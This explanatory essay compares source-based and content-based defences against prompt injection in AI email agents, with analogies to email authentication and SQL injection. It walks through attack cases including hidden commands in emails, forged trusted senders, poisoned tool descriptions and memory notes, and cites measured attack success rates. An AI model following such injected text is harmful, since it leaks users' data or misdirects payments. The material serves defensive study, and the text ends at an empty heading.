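# Combining identity-based and content-based defences against prompt injection

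## What the two kinds of defence check

Prompt injection, named in 2022, is an attack in which text placed in a language model's input makes the system follow instructions that its operator or user did not give. It has become more serious as developers have turned language models into agents, programs in which a model reads email or web pages, runs code and acts on someone's behalf. An injection that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent send its user's files to a stranger.

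Defences against prompt injection fall roughly into two kinds. Identity-based defences check where a piece of text came from and what authority that source has, while content-based defences check what the text says or what the agent is about to do. The two kinds may stop many of the same attacks, so a system with both is not necessarily much safer than a system with one. How much safer it is depends on the information available to each check.

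### One sequence of tokens

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent usually builds up its input. The developer writes a system prompt that sets out how the agent should behave and describes the tools it can call. The user's request comes next. The model then either answers or names a tool to call. If it names a tool, the surrounding program runs it, adds the result to the existing text, and passes all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model treats the task as complete.

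An office manager uses an assistant that can read and send email, and asks it to find the Hartley invoice and send the bank details to the accounts department. By the time the assistant writes to accounts, its input contains the developer's rules, the manager's one-sentence request, and the full text of every message it opened, including some from people the manager has never met. Each route by which text reaches the model (system prompt, user's message, tool output) is called a channel.

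All the channels end up in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers separate the parts with role tags, which imply a ranking. According to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, system text outranks the user's message, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as commands. Nothing in the model's architecture enforces this ranking. The same layers process every part of the sequence, so there is no hard boundary between instructions and data, a point that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) makes about agents in general. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that the model only ever predicts the next token, and that the vulnerability may well never be completely fixed.

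Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the system break its developer's rules. In the indirect form, the user is honest and the attacker plants text in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or an email. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that call tools, makes the same distinction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Some writers use the term "prompt injection" only for the indirect form. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, for example, covers only text from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. The indirect form is the one that matters for the office manager, because she is the victim and can set off the attack just by asking for her mail.

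### Source, text and action

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection as a mismatch of authority, in which content gains influence over an agent although its source has no right to direct it. An identity-based defence addresses this mismatch by treating text according to where it came from and what authority that source has, regardless of what the text says. David C relays a simple version from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing someone's text drops to that person's privileges. An assistant that had just opened a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could.

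"Identity" here means the source of the text. A rule that the system must never follow instructions in text from the inbox is identity-based, even if nobody has verified who wrote the emails. Such a rule needs provenance, which is a record of the source of each piece of text or value, kept as the text or value moves through the system.

Engineers have built this into systems at several levels. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) lists training that teaches models to prioritise privileged instructions, marks around untrusted text in the prompt, separate internal representations for instructions and data, and designs that keep untrusted data away from the part of the system that decides what happens next. Defences that rely on the model to respect a label are weaker because it may fail to do so, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026)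 accordingly rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that creates no hard security boundary. A deterministic rule, which is a check in ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input, does not depend on how the model interprets text.

A content-based defence judges a text or proposed action by what it says or is meant to do, whatever its source. The most familiar example is the injection classifier, a model trained to flag injected instructions in the input before the agent acts. An intent check instead tests whether the agent's proposed action, such as sending an email with a particular attachment to a particular address, serves the user's stated request. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* points out that the presence of an injection and the success of an attack are separate events. A classifier can therefore flag an email that the agent would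 have ignored, while an intent check can let a poisoned email through without harm if the email never leads to a bad action.

An intent check depends on source in one respect, because it must trust the channel that the user's request comes from. Usage of the terms also varies. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence of the same name, classes source marks and role training as "content-based", along with classifiers. Source marks and role training both rely on a label of origin, so they are identity-based under the definitions above.

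### Five attacks on an email assistant

**1. An open command.** A stranger's email tells the assistant to forward the manager's recent contracts to an outside address. An identity-based rule can apply regardless of the wording, because inbox text has no authority to give commands. A classifier can detect the instruction, and an intent check can detect that the user did not request the action. The classifier is probably the weakest of the three, since there are endless ways to rephrase a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It read like a routine follow-up on a staff restructuring and claimed that the assistant was authorised to submit an employee's name and address to an external system. The attack worked half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, filters on incoming text do not usually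 catch such messages, because spotting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

**2. A false fact.** This time the email says that Hartley has changed banks and gives a new account number, but it contains no command. The assistant sends that number to accounts, as the manager asked, and accounts pays the attacker. Strictly speaking, this is not prompt injection, because the assistant follows only the manager's instructions, but an agent that reads email will still encounter it.

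A classifier trained to detect instructions has nothing to flag when an email only gives a false account number. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) makes the more general point that current defences assume an injection arrives as an instruction, so they largely miss manipulation by false claims. The intent check also misses the false number, because the action itself is correct. An identity-based defence can help if someone has written a rule about which sources may supply bank details. The agent can't simply distrust the inbox, because some tasks require it to rely on outside text. In an example from *APEX*, a user asks an agent to pay Alice without stating her account number, so the agent has to read it from a tool. Even a rule that names the permitted source will pass the false number if the attacker has taken over Hartley's real mailbox.

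False claims do not always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a 2026 test by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. However, a code reviewer can inspect the code itself, while an email assistant has no comparable way to inspect an account number.

**3. A harmful instruction in a trusted channel.** The manager copies a paragraph from a website into her request without noticing that it contains an instruction. Greshake and colleagues described this trick in 2023. The record of origin lists the text as the user's because she sent it, though she didn't write it. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) note in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* that the model usually receives the whole message as one block, with no mark showing where the pasted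 text ends.

The experiment had no attacker. It gave 20 models 300 editing tasks, each with a pasted text followed on the next line by a stray remark from the user, and measured how often the remark ended up in the edited text. The rates ranged from 7.7% to 66.7%. Putting markers around the pasted text lowered the rate significantly in 19 of the 20 models, so it is worth recording which parts of a user's message were pasted instead of labelling all of it "user". Since September 2026, the chat box of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the VS Code editor has marked pastes that exceed 800 characters or contain more than two line breaks. Shorter pastes remain unmarked, and people often paste instructions that they want the model to follow.

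The intent check also struggles, because the pasted instruction is now part of the request it compares the action against. It does better when the developer installs an email tool whose description includes an instruction to copy all outgoing mail to an outsider. An identity-based rule lets that instruction through because the description has the developer's authority, but the intent check can flag the extra recipient because the manager's request doesn't include it. A classifier could catch either version if the developer runs it on the channel that carries the instruction.

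**4. Imitation of a trusted source.** A stranger's email includes text made to look like a second message, from a colleague of the manager. Choi and colleagues explain this attack by dividing an agent's data into a trusted part, such as the sender's address that the mail service fills in, and an untrusted part, such as the body of the message. In an ordinary injection, the model treats the attacker's text as part of its instructions, but here it treats the text as trusted data and continues the user's task based on false information.

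An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced 108 attacks of this sort. Without added defences, 49.1% of attempts achieved the attacker's goal, although the same agent resisted nearly all of 935 ordinary injected commands from an existing benchmark. An injection classifier flagged none of the 108. An intent check allowed 94 and referred 14 to a human, only one of them for the right reason. Strict provenance tracking stopped every attack, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Identity-based defence can therefore stop these attacks when code outside the model tracks where text came from, though the agent becomes less useful. It is much less reliable when the model has to work out the source itself, because models tend to judge who is speaking by how the text sounds.

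**5. Text that returns from memory.** The stranger's email gets the assistant to save a note saying that the manager likes copies of invoices sent to a certain address. Weeks later the assistant reads the note back as its own record of her wishes. Greshake and colleagues foresaw injections that persist between sessions, and *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a design for managing agents' memory, treats persistence as a critical aspect of indirect injection. An identity-based rule can still refuse the note if its provenance is stored with it, but not if the program treats everything in memory as trusted. Models may also lose provenance labels when they summarise and rephrase what they store. A classifier can check the text when it is saved and again when it is read back, but by then the note may state a preference without containing a command. An intent check can flag the extra recipient unless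 it counts stored preferences as part of what the user wants.

The table shows what each defence could do if it worked as designed. The entries are predictions from the definitions, and evidence from real systems may confirm or refute them.

| Attack on the email assistant | Identity-based defence | Injection classifier (content-based) | Intent check (content-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open command in a stranger's email | Stops it, however the attacker words it | Stops it unless the wording disguises it | Stops it: nobody requested the action |
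| 2. False account number, no command | Stops it only with a rule on who may supply the number, and only if that source is honest | Misses it | Misses it: the action matches the request |
| 3a. Instruction in text the user pasted | Misses it, unless the system records pastes separately | Can stop it | Unreliable: the paste is part of the request |
| 3b. Instruction in an installed tool's description | Misses it | Can stop it, if it covers tool descriptions | Can stop it |
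| 4. Imitation of a trusted source | Stops it if code keeps the record; unreliable if the model infers the source | Can stop forged commands; misses forged facts | Can stop off-task actions; misses forged facts |
| 5. Attacker's text read back from memory | Stops it if the note keeps its provenance | Can stop it at saving or reading back | Can stop it, unless stored notes count as the user's wishes |

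An identity-based system that reliably stopped pasted instructions without recording that they had been pasted would be evidence against the table, as would a classifier that identified a false account number from the email alone.

### What a second layer could add

Those rows show why the two defences are worth combining: each stops some attacks that the other misses. Together they should cover more attacks, because a rule about sources stops the open command in any wording, and an intent check catches the poisoned tool description that the rule lets through. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a paper on a monitor for injections, calls methods that detect injections complementary to methods that prevent their effects, and recommends combining them as defence in depth, so that an attack that passes one layer still has to pass another. Where both defences could stop the same attack, one may catch it when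 the other fails, but how much this helps depends on whether they fail independently, that is, whether a miss by one leaves the chance of a miss by the other unchanged. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defences and revises the attack until it works, will look for text that passes both. Each layer also adds its own false alarms, blocking something legitimate. Against some attacks, most clearly the false account number from Hartley's own mailbox, a second layer of this sort adds nothing. To limit the damage from attacks that get through, both David C and OpenAI rely on hard constraints on what the agent can do. In the manager's office, such a constraint might be a rule that nobody pays a new account before telephoning the supplier.

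## Email: checking the sender and checking the message

Mail providers have long checked both the senders and the contents of messages, and attackers have changed their methods as the checks improved. Phishing emails aim to fool people rather than language models, but the defences against them are also either identity-based or content-based. The record of these defences is therefore a test of the predictions in the five-attack table.

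### What the three protocols verify

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, originally had no way to check who had sent a message. Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020), in *Composition Kills*, point out that any machine on the internet could therefore send mail in somebody else's name. A message also carries at least two sender addresses. The "envelope" address, which recipients rarely see, identifies who transmitted the message. The From line, which the mail program displays, identifies who wrote it. SMTP does not require the two to match. From the early 2000s, engineers added three protocols to make forgery harder.

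SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, checks the machine that delivers the message. The owner of a domain such as bank.example publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The list is in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. A receiving server takes the domain from the envelope address, looks up the list, and checks whether the delivering machine's IP address is on it. Legitimate mail can fail this check if it is forwarded, because the forwarding server is not on the original sender's list.

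With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server uses a private key to sign the body of the message and some of its headers, then attaches the signature and the name of the signing domain. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from the DNS and verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's private key signed those parts of the message and that nobody has altered them since. The signature can survive forwarding.

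Neither SPF nor DKIM checks the From line, so fraudsters can pass both with their own domain and still display the bank's address. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) addresses this by comparing the domain in the From line with the domains that SPF and DKIM verified. A match with either is enough. By default, two domains match if they share a registered domain, as news.bank.example and bank.example do. If neither matches, the receiving server looks up the policy that the owner of the From domain has published, which may be to reject the message, quarantine it or take no action.

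A DMARC pass ties a message to the domain in its From line, but it does not identify the writer or show that the writer is honest. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) notes that email authentication protocols cannot stop attackers who use compromised accounts or visually deceptive names. An identity-based defence also needs rules for what each sender may request, which these protocols do not provide.

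### What a filter examines

Most phishing detectors analyse an email's text, links and attachments, and details such as when it was sent, according to Luo and colleagues. The commercial detectors of Barracuda Networks, the security company that supplied their data, combine the wording of the body with facts about the linked website. Gmail added a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam in 2024, and Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that this model alone blocked 20% more spam than before.

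Filters also use the sender's record. SpamAssassin, for example, scores a message partly on how much spam has come from the same IP and email addresses. An ordinary spam filter therefore already combines identity-based and content-based defences. Reputation relies on authentication, since a sender's good record doesn't protect anyone if others can send mail under the same name.

### Three messages to the office manager

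Suppose the office manager receives a notice that her account is about to close. The From line shows her bank's real domain, but a fraudster sent the message from another server. The fraudster's own domain may pass SPF, but it doesn't match the From line, and the fraudster lacks the key to sign as the bank. The message therefore fails DMARC regardless of its wording. It is harder to catch with a text filter, because it can copy a real notice word for word and change only the link. The sender check is clearly better here, provided that the bank has told receivers to act on failures. Many domain owners have not done this; Valimail (2026), a company that sells DMARC services, puts the share of domains that enforce a policy at 42%.

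The next message is an invoice from a domain that the fraudster registered last week, with a name close to that of a real supplier. The fraudster has set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and the message correctly passes all three because it does come from the domain in the From line. A filter can still catch the wording or the link, and the domain has no history to count in its favour. Distrusting new domains would catch only a small share of phishing by itself. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*, the security firm Darktrace detected more than 32 million phishing emails in 2025, and 1.6 million of them, or about 5%, came from newly created domains.

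Finally, an attacker who has stolen a colleague's password sends the manager a link to a "new contract". The message comes from the company's own server with a valid signature and the colleague's correct address, and the colleague's good record now helps the attacker. A filter has difficulty detecting the attack from the text because office workers often send each other links to contracts. The remaining clues are the website behind the link and any unusual account activity, such as a sudden message to sixty people.

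### Phishing from hijacked accounts

In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied attacks like the one from the colleague's account. They analysed 113 million emails sent between April and October 2018 by employees of 92 organisations, all Barracuda customers, and found 1,902 phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. They had chosen 23 of the 92 organisations because these had already reported such attacks. The other 69 were a random sample, so they give a better idea of how common the problem is. Ten of them (14%) had at least one incident in the seven months. At least 11% of the attackers went on to take over another employee's account.

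Some attackers put in effort. One replied to recipients who asked whether the email was genuine, and deleted the evidence from the colleague's mailbox. Most attackers used generic messages, usually a shared document or a warning about the recipient's account.

The researchers had to distinguish hijacked accounts from outsiders who imitated an employee's address. One sign they used was that the email passed SPF or DKIM, which in this setting helped to confirm that the attacker controlled the real account.

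The detector looked at how many people an email went to, how closely that group resembled the recipients of earlier emails, whether the text contained any of about 150 phrases common in phishing, and how obscure the linked websites were. In the trained model, the two recipient measures together carried 51% of the weight, the obscurity of the website 42%, and the suspicious phrases 6%. Two alternative detectors, which looked for rare links in messages whose wording resembled phishing, found less than a tenth as many attacks. The first detector therefore caught hijacked accounts mostly by checking what the account was doing, which is more like checking an agent's proposed action than running an injection classifier.

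On 87 million later emails, the detector caught 96 of 110 known incidents (87.3%) and raised just over 300 false alarms, fewer than four per million emails. Because attacks were so rare, about three in four alerts were still false. Earlier systems that modelled each employee's habits had false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, which at this volume of mail would produce far more alerts than a security team could review.

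The detection rate probably overstates the detector's performance, because the detector alone found 49 of the 110 incidents. It caught 47 (77%) of the 61 incidents that users had reported, although some of the 14 it missed used malicious attachments, which it was not designed to detect. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who wrote to a few carefully chosen people could evade both the users and the detector.

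### Gaps between components

DMARC depends on the results of SPF and DKIM, and what the recipient sees also depends on the mail program. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, attributes the problems to the protocols' piecemeal development, which has made them hard to reason about in combination. Chen and colleagues looked for cases where two components interpret the same message differently. They assumed that the impersonated sites had set up all three protocols correctly and that mail services rejected anything that failed DMARC, so no message with a forged sender should get through.

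They tested 10 popular email providers and 19 mail programs and web interfaces, and found 18 types of attack, which fell into three groups:

- **Disagreement inside the server.** One component verified a particular identity while another assumed that it had verified a different one, so a forged message could pass. Six of the ten providers were vulnerable.
- **Disagreement between the server and the mail program.** The server verified one sender address and the program displayed another. All ten providers were vulnerable.
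- **Reuse of signed mail.** An attacker added deceptive material to a genuine message in places that the signature did not cover, and the recipient saw that material under a valid signature. All ten providers were vulnerable.

Many of these gaps came from features that worked as intended and were harmless until engineers combined them with other components, so they are hard to find by testing each part separately. They can also be hard to close. The provider Mail.ru told the researchers that it could not yet block ambiguous sender addresses because too many legitimate messages had unusual headers. Google fixed two of the attacks straight away, but Microsoft disregarded the report on the grounds that the attacks relied on social engineering.

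The tests are six years old, and providers have since fixed some of the flaws, but attackers still exploit gaps where one mail system hands messages to another. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large internet network and sells email security, describes one such gap. Some companies route incoming mail through an outside gateway before it reaches Microsoft's Office 365. Office 365 may then fail to recheck the original sender, and may treat a forged message as internal because it came from the trusted gateway.

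Such a gateway is often an extra spam filter. Luo and colleagues found that 75% of the organisations in their data used a filtering service in front of their mailboxes. Installing a content-based defence can therefore weaken a company's identity-based one. Chen and colleagues had warned that adding sanitisers and monitors to a weak authentication system can create new vulnerabilities.

### What stricter rules changed

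Since February 2024, Gmail has required senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, and match the From line to at least one verified domain. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets out these rules and announces stricter enforcement from November 2025, including permanent rejection of some mail. Yahoo introduced similar requirements, according to the email company Mailgun. Google allows the DMARC policy to be "none", so a sender can comply without asking anyone to block forgeries of its domain.

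Google also tells these senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Here the two kinds of defence support each other, because recipients judge the messages and authentication ensures that their complaints count against the right sender.

The rules had a large effect on authentication itself. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that Google counted 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer in 2024. These numbers do not measure fraud, since many honest senders had set up their systems badly. Google also says users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. It credits new security features, including the language model, so the drop does not show how much the authentication rules contributed.

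Darktrace found that 62% of the 17.8 million phishing emails it detected between December 2023 and July 2024 had passed DMARC, according to BetaNews' *62 percent of phishing emails pass DMARC checks* (2024). Its figure for the whole of 2024 was 70% of 30.4 million, according to Security Magazine's *Phishing remains the preferred technique among threat actors* (2025), and Infosecurity Magazine gives 70% again for 2025. Darktrace sells a product that catches what other defences miss, so it has an interest in high figures. The figures may also be high because mailbox providers had already blocked much of the phishing that failed DMARC.

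Luo and colleagues' data gives a much lower figure for an earlier period. It covers more than 800,000 phishing emails and 4 billion others that reached company mailboxes in three separate months of 2020 and 2021. In January 2020, 10.4% of the phishing emails passed DMARC, but only 30.0% of the clean mail did. A company that rejected every failure would have lost 70% of its legitimate messages. A failure was therefore weak evidence of phishing. It raised the odds that a message was phishing by just over a quarter, because 89.6% of phishing failed, compared with 70.0% of clean mail.

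A failed DMARC check is stronger evidence of phishing once most honest senders authenticate. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, puts the pass rate for all mail at about 89%. Given Darktrace's 70% pass rate for phishing, a failure would more than double the odds of phishing, while a pass would lower them by only about a fifth. This calculation is rough because it combines two different samples. Cloudflare's own threat report found that 46% of emails failed DMARC, in a sample of 450 million according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found*. Still, the calculation suggests that the provider rules mainly made forged mail easier to spot and did little to make authenticated mail trustworthy.

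Some messages get past both kinds of check. Darktrace describes a campaign in which phishing emails came from familiar or professional-looking organisations, had unremarkable subject lines and passed SPF, and in some cases DKIM and DMARC as well. Microsoft's filter rated all of them as not spam. A compromised business account can help an attacker evade both defences, because it supplies valid authentication and a believable reason to write. The two failures then share a cause, so they are not independent.

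Luo and colleagues provide a rare measurement of what source information adds to existing phishing detectors. More than a third of the phishing in their data came from highly reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, which a company can't block without losing much legitimate mail. Other networks sent almost only phishing, but attackers moved between them, so fixed blocklists went out of date. Barracuda therefore deployed a detector that continually updated its record of how much phishing each network sent. Over four and a half months, it identified 3–5% more attacks than the company's existing detectors had caught, a modest improvement.

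### How far the comparison carries

A mail server verifies a signature in ordinary code, so persuasive wording in the body cannot change the result. But a language model may disregard labels showing where text came from. Email is therefore a fair comparison for agents only where code outside the language model tracks sources. Even then, the results in *Composition Kills* suggest checking that every component assigns the same source to a given piece of text.

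In another respect, identity-based defences can work better for an agent than they do for email. A mail server has to accept messages from strangers, but an agent's developer can decide that no email may give the agent commands, whoever sent it. An attacker who hijacked a colleague's account would then gain no authority over the agent, but could still use the account to send it false facts, such as the new account number from Hartley's real mailbox.

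Email authentication is also coarse, because DKIM ties a whole message to a domain, and a colleague's genuine message may quote text from a stranger. An agent that reads the message needs the source of each passage, which the mail protocols do not supply.

The performance of email filters is weak evidence of how well injection classifiers will work. Filters can use the sender's record, the age of a domain and the list of recipients, whereas a classifier that sees only the text can't. Email also has human readers. Ho and colleagues estimate that attackers compromised one new account for every 542 fellow employees they wrote to, though the method probably misses some successes. Most phishing that reached an inbox therefore failed, and an agent that acts on everything it reads could lose the protection that human readers provide.

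## SQL injection: separating code from data and filtering requests

Programs send commands to most databases in SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters text in a web form or similar field, and the database runs part of that text as a command. A program can keep each individual value separate from the commands around it, whereas an email signature covers a whole message.

Developers have two main defences against SQL injection. A parameterised query treats everything a user supplies as data, whatever it contains, so it is an identity-based defence. A web application firewall is content-based because it searches incoming requests for text that looks like an attack.

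### How a name becomes part of a command

Suppose the office manager's company has a web page for looking up suppliers' telephone numbers. She types a name, and the program joins it to a command that the developer wrote in advance. When she enters Hartley, the database receives this:

```
SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Hartley'
```

The quotation marks show where the name starts and ends. If she looks up O'Brien, the joined command becomes:

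```
SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name and the remaining letters as part of the command. Those letters aren't valid SQL, so the search fails. The manager has changed the command's structure just by typing a real name. An attacker can do the same on purpose, using text that keeps the command valid but makes it return every record or alter the data.

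A parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement, has a placeholder instead of the name:

```
SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?
```

The program sends this command first, and the database works out its structure, which is a search of one table with one condition and one empty slot. The program then sends the name separately. Because the structure is already fixed, the database can only compare the name with the ones it has stored. It finds O'Brien, and if an attacker enters SQL, it looks for a supplier with that text as its name. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web security non-profit, concludes that the database will always distinguish code from data, regardless of the input.

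SQL itself does not separate commands from the data they act on. ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it’s time to delete SQL injection flaws* quotes a description that attributes the flaw to SQL making "no real distinction between the control and data planes". The placeholder adds this distinction, which is possible because a database can look up a name without interpreting it.

### What the separation covers

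A placeholder completely separates its value from the SQL code. The database never reads the value as SQL, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing it.

Some parts of a command can't go in a placeholder, including table names, column names and the sort order. OWASP recommends that the program choose these from a fixed list, so that the user's text never enters the command. Some databases also hold ready-made commands, called stored procedures. If one of these builds a command by joining strings, a value passed to it through a placeholder may still end up as code.

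A placeholder also doesn't check whether a value is true or whether the user has a right to it. If a fraudster enters a new account number for Hartley in an ordinary form, a parameterised query stores the false number as entered. OWASP also warns that attackers can replace a permitted value with one that the application is allowed to access but they are not. The false account number exposed the same gap in the email assistant. A partial remedy is to give each part of an application only the database permissions it needs. A login page, for example, needs to read usernames and passwords but not change them.

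In practice, the bigger problem is that developers don't always use placeholders. MySQL, a widely used database, has supported prepared statements since 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), by the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Twenty years later, the two agencies still found SQL injection flaws prevalent in commercial software.

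Their alert responded to attacks on MOVEit, a file transfer product, as Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* reports. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data from organisations that ran MOVEit. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count by the security company Emsisoft of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people. The agencies attribute such flaws to developers who mix users' text into database commands. MOVEit must therefore have contained at least one query that did not separate the two, which was enough to expose customers who had not written it.

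### What a web application firewall adds

A web application firewall inspects each request from a user before it reaches the application. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) explains that the firewall splits the request into fields, such as the web address and the contents of a form, and compares them with a set of rules. A simple rule might block any request in which a certain field contains the SQL command for deleting a table. The firewall can also log the request or make the user solve a puzzle. Many firewalls base their rules on the Core Rule Set, a public collection that OWASP maintains, and some add machine learning.

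Companies use these firewalls partly because they can't always fix the application. They may not have its source code, or an old program may contain undiscovered queries that join user input to SQL code. A firewall can cover these queries before anyone finds them.

Filtering requests can also protect software while its users wait to install a patch. In August 2026, attackers exploited an SQL injection flaw in Metabase, a tool for exploring business data, before its maker knew of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Metabase zero-day exploited to access Framework customer data* (2026) reports that the flaw could give an outsider administrator access without a password. Metabase told customers who couldn't upgrade immediately to block all requests to the address that handled password resets. This was cruder than a content-based rule, since it also stopped honest users from resetting their passwords,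 but it was quick. Speed mattered because unprotected customers could lose data. *Mathspace Data Breach Affects 1.08 Million Students, Parents and Staff* (Waqas, 2026) describes how attackers used a Metabase flaw to download account data from one education company.

The firewall's logs are useful even when every query is safe. An attack on a parameterised query fails quietly, as a search that finds nothing, but a firewall can alert the security team to the attempt. Without a timely warning, companies may learn of a theft much too late. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit SQL injection flaw to steal patient data* (2026) describes an attack on Medyc, a Polish medical records system. According to a clinic that used it, an attacker exploited an SQL injection flaw on 22 and 23 August 2026 and copied the database. The vendor detected the attack on the night of 8 September, more than two weeks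 later, and then restricted the database permissions.

### How often attacks pass the filter

*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026) tested firewalls against SQL injection inputs from seven automated generators. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of a generator's inputs that got past the firewalls.

| Firewall | Share of inputs that passed |
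|---|---|
| ModSecurity and Coraza (open-source rules), least strict setting | 0–16% |
| ModSecurity and Coraza, two stricter settings | 0–2% |
| AWS | 0–33% |
| Cloudflare | 7–50% |
| Two machine-learning filters from research | 38–92% |

Not every input that passed was a working attack. Depending on the generator, only 21–64% of inputs ran as SQL on a test database. The study's headline evasion rate of 22.73% is an average that includes the result of this database test, so it doesn't measure firewall evasion alone. Without the test, the same generator's average is about 18.6%.

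The results were worse when the researchers gave one generator better starting examples. About half of its inputs then passed ModSecurity's least strict setting, about half passed AWS's firewall, and 98% ran on the test database. None passed the stricter ModSecurity and Coraza settings. Written rules did much better than the two machine-learning filters, but those filters were research prototypes trained on public data, and commercial ones may be stronger.

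Stricter rules can also block legitimate requests, so Karakoc and Yilmaz tested only low to moderate settings. A shop whose firewall blocked legitimate customers would soon loosen the rules.

Akhavani and colleagues found 1,207 ways to get attacks past the firewalls they tested without changing the text of the attack. They varied the format of the surrounding request until the firewall and the application interpreted it differently. Chen and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch between mail servers and mail programs. A tool that enforced the official format standards blocked or corrected all the requests that had evaded the firewalls, so this weakness can be fixed deterministically, without having to recognise attacks.

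A low pass rate can also be misleading, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, since a rule that blocks one input will usually block similar ones. But a persistent attacker can still have a higher chance of success than a single input does, which is another reason to watch the logs.

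### When stored data becomes trusted

Suppose O'Brien registers as a supplier through a form that uses a parameterised query. The database stores the name correctly, including the apostrophe. Later, another program reads the suppliers' names and inserts each one into the text of a new SQL command, because its developer assumed that anything in the company's database was safe. The apostrophe breaks that command. An attacker who registered under a carefully chosen name could make the database run that name as code.

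This is second-order injection, a failure to track the text's provenance. The text came from a stranger, but the month-end program treats it as the company's own because it now comes from the company's database. A firewall is unlikely to catch it, because the name may look harmless when it arrives and the month-end program later reads it without a web request for the firewall to inspect.

Developers can remedy this by parameterising every query, including those that use the company's own data. The database then treats only the text that the developer wrote as code, regardless of where a value came from, so stored names do not need labels of origin.

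An email assistant has the same problem when it reads back a note that a stranger's message led it to save. The developer can't solve it the same way, because the assistant reads its notes in order to act on them. The system needs a record of where each note came from to distinguish the manager's preferences from an attacker's.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In a December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns people who know SQL injection well against assuming that prompt injection has a similar cure. His example is a recruitment system that uses a language model to check whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides text in the CV that tells the model to approve it. A database could hold the whole CV as a value in a slot, but a language model has no slot or other enforced boundary between the request and the CV.

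In David C's view, training models to prioritise instructions, marking untrusted text and detecting injections all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so he advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks rather than expect to eliminate them.

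His main recommendation is to design systems on the assumption that an attacker who gets text into the model can use any tool the model can, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. Marking untrusted text is worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, but he is wary of filters that block known phrases and of any product advertised as able to "stop" prompt injection. He also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and failed calls may reveal them before they succeed. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

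David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which he says peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases but most had not yet defended them. He says the flaw is now rare in websites. It may well be rarer than it was, but the Metabase and Medyc thefts show that it still does serious damage.

His argument is strongest for text that the model has to read. It is less conclusive for a whole system, because SQL also mixed commands and data, and placeholders were added to separate them. Developers can build some separation around a model too. CaMeL, for example, is a design that keeps untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. The manager's assistant could forward an attachment to accounts without the model reading it. But something has to read the messages to find the one with the Hartley invoice, and whatever reads them may be misled.

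### How much work is left for the filter

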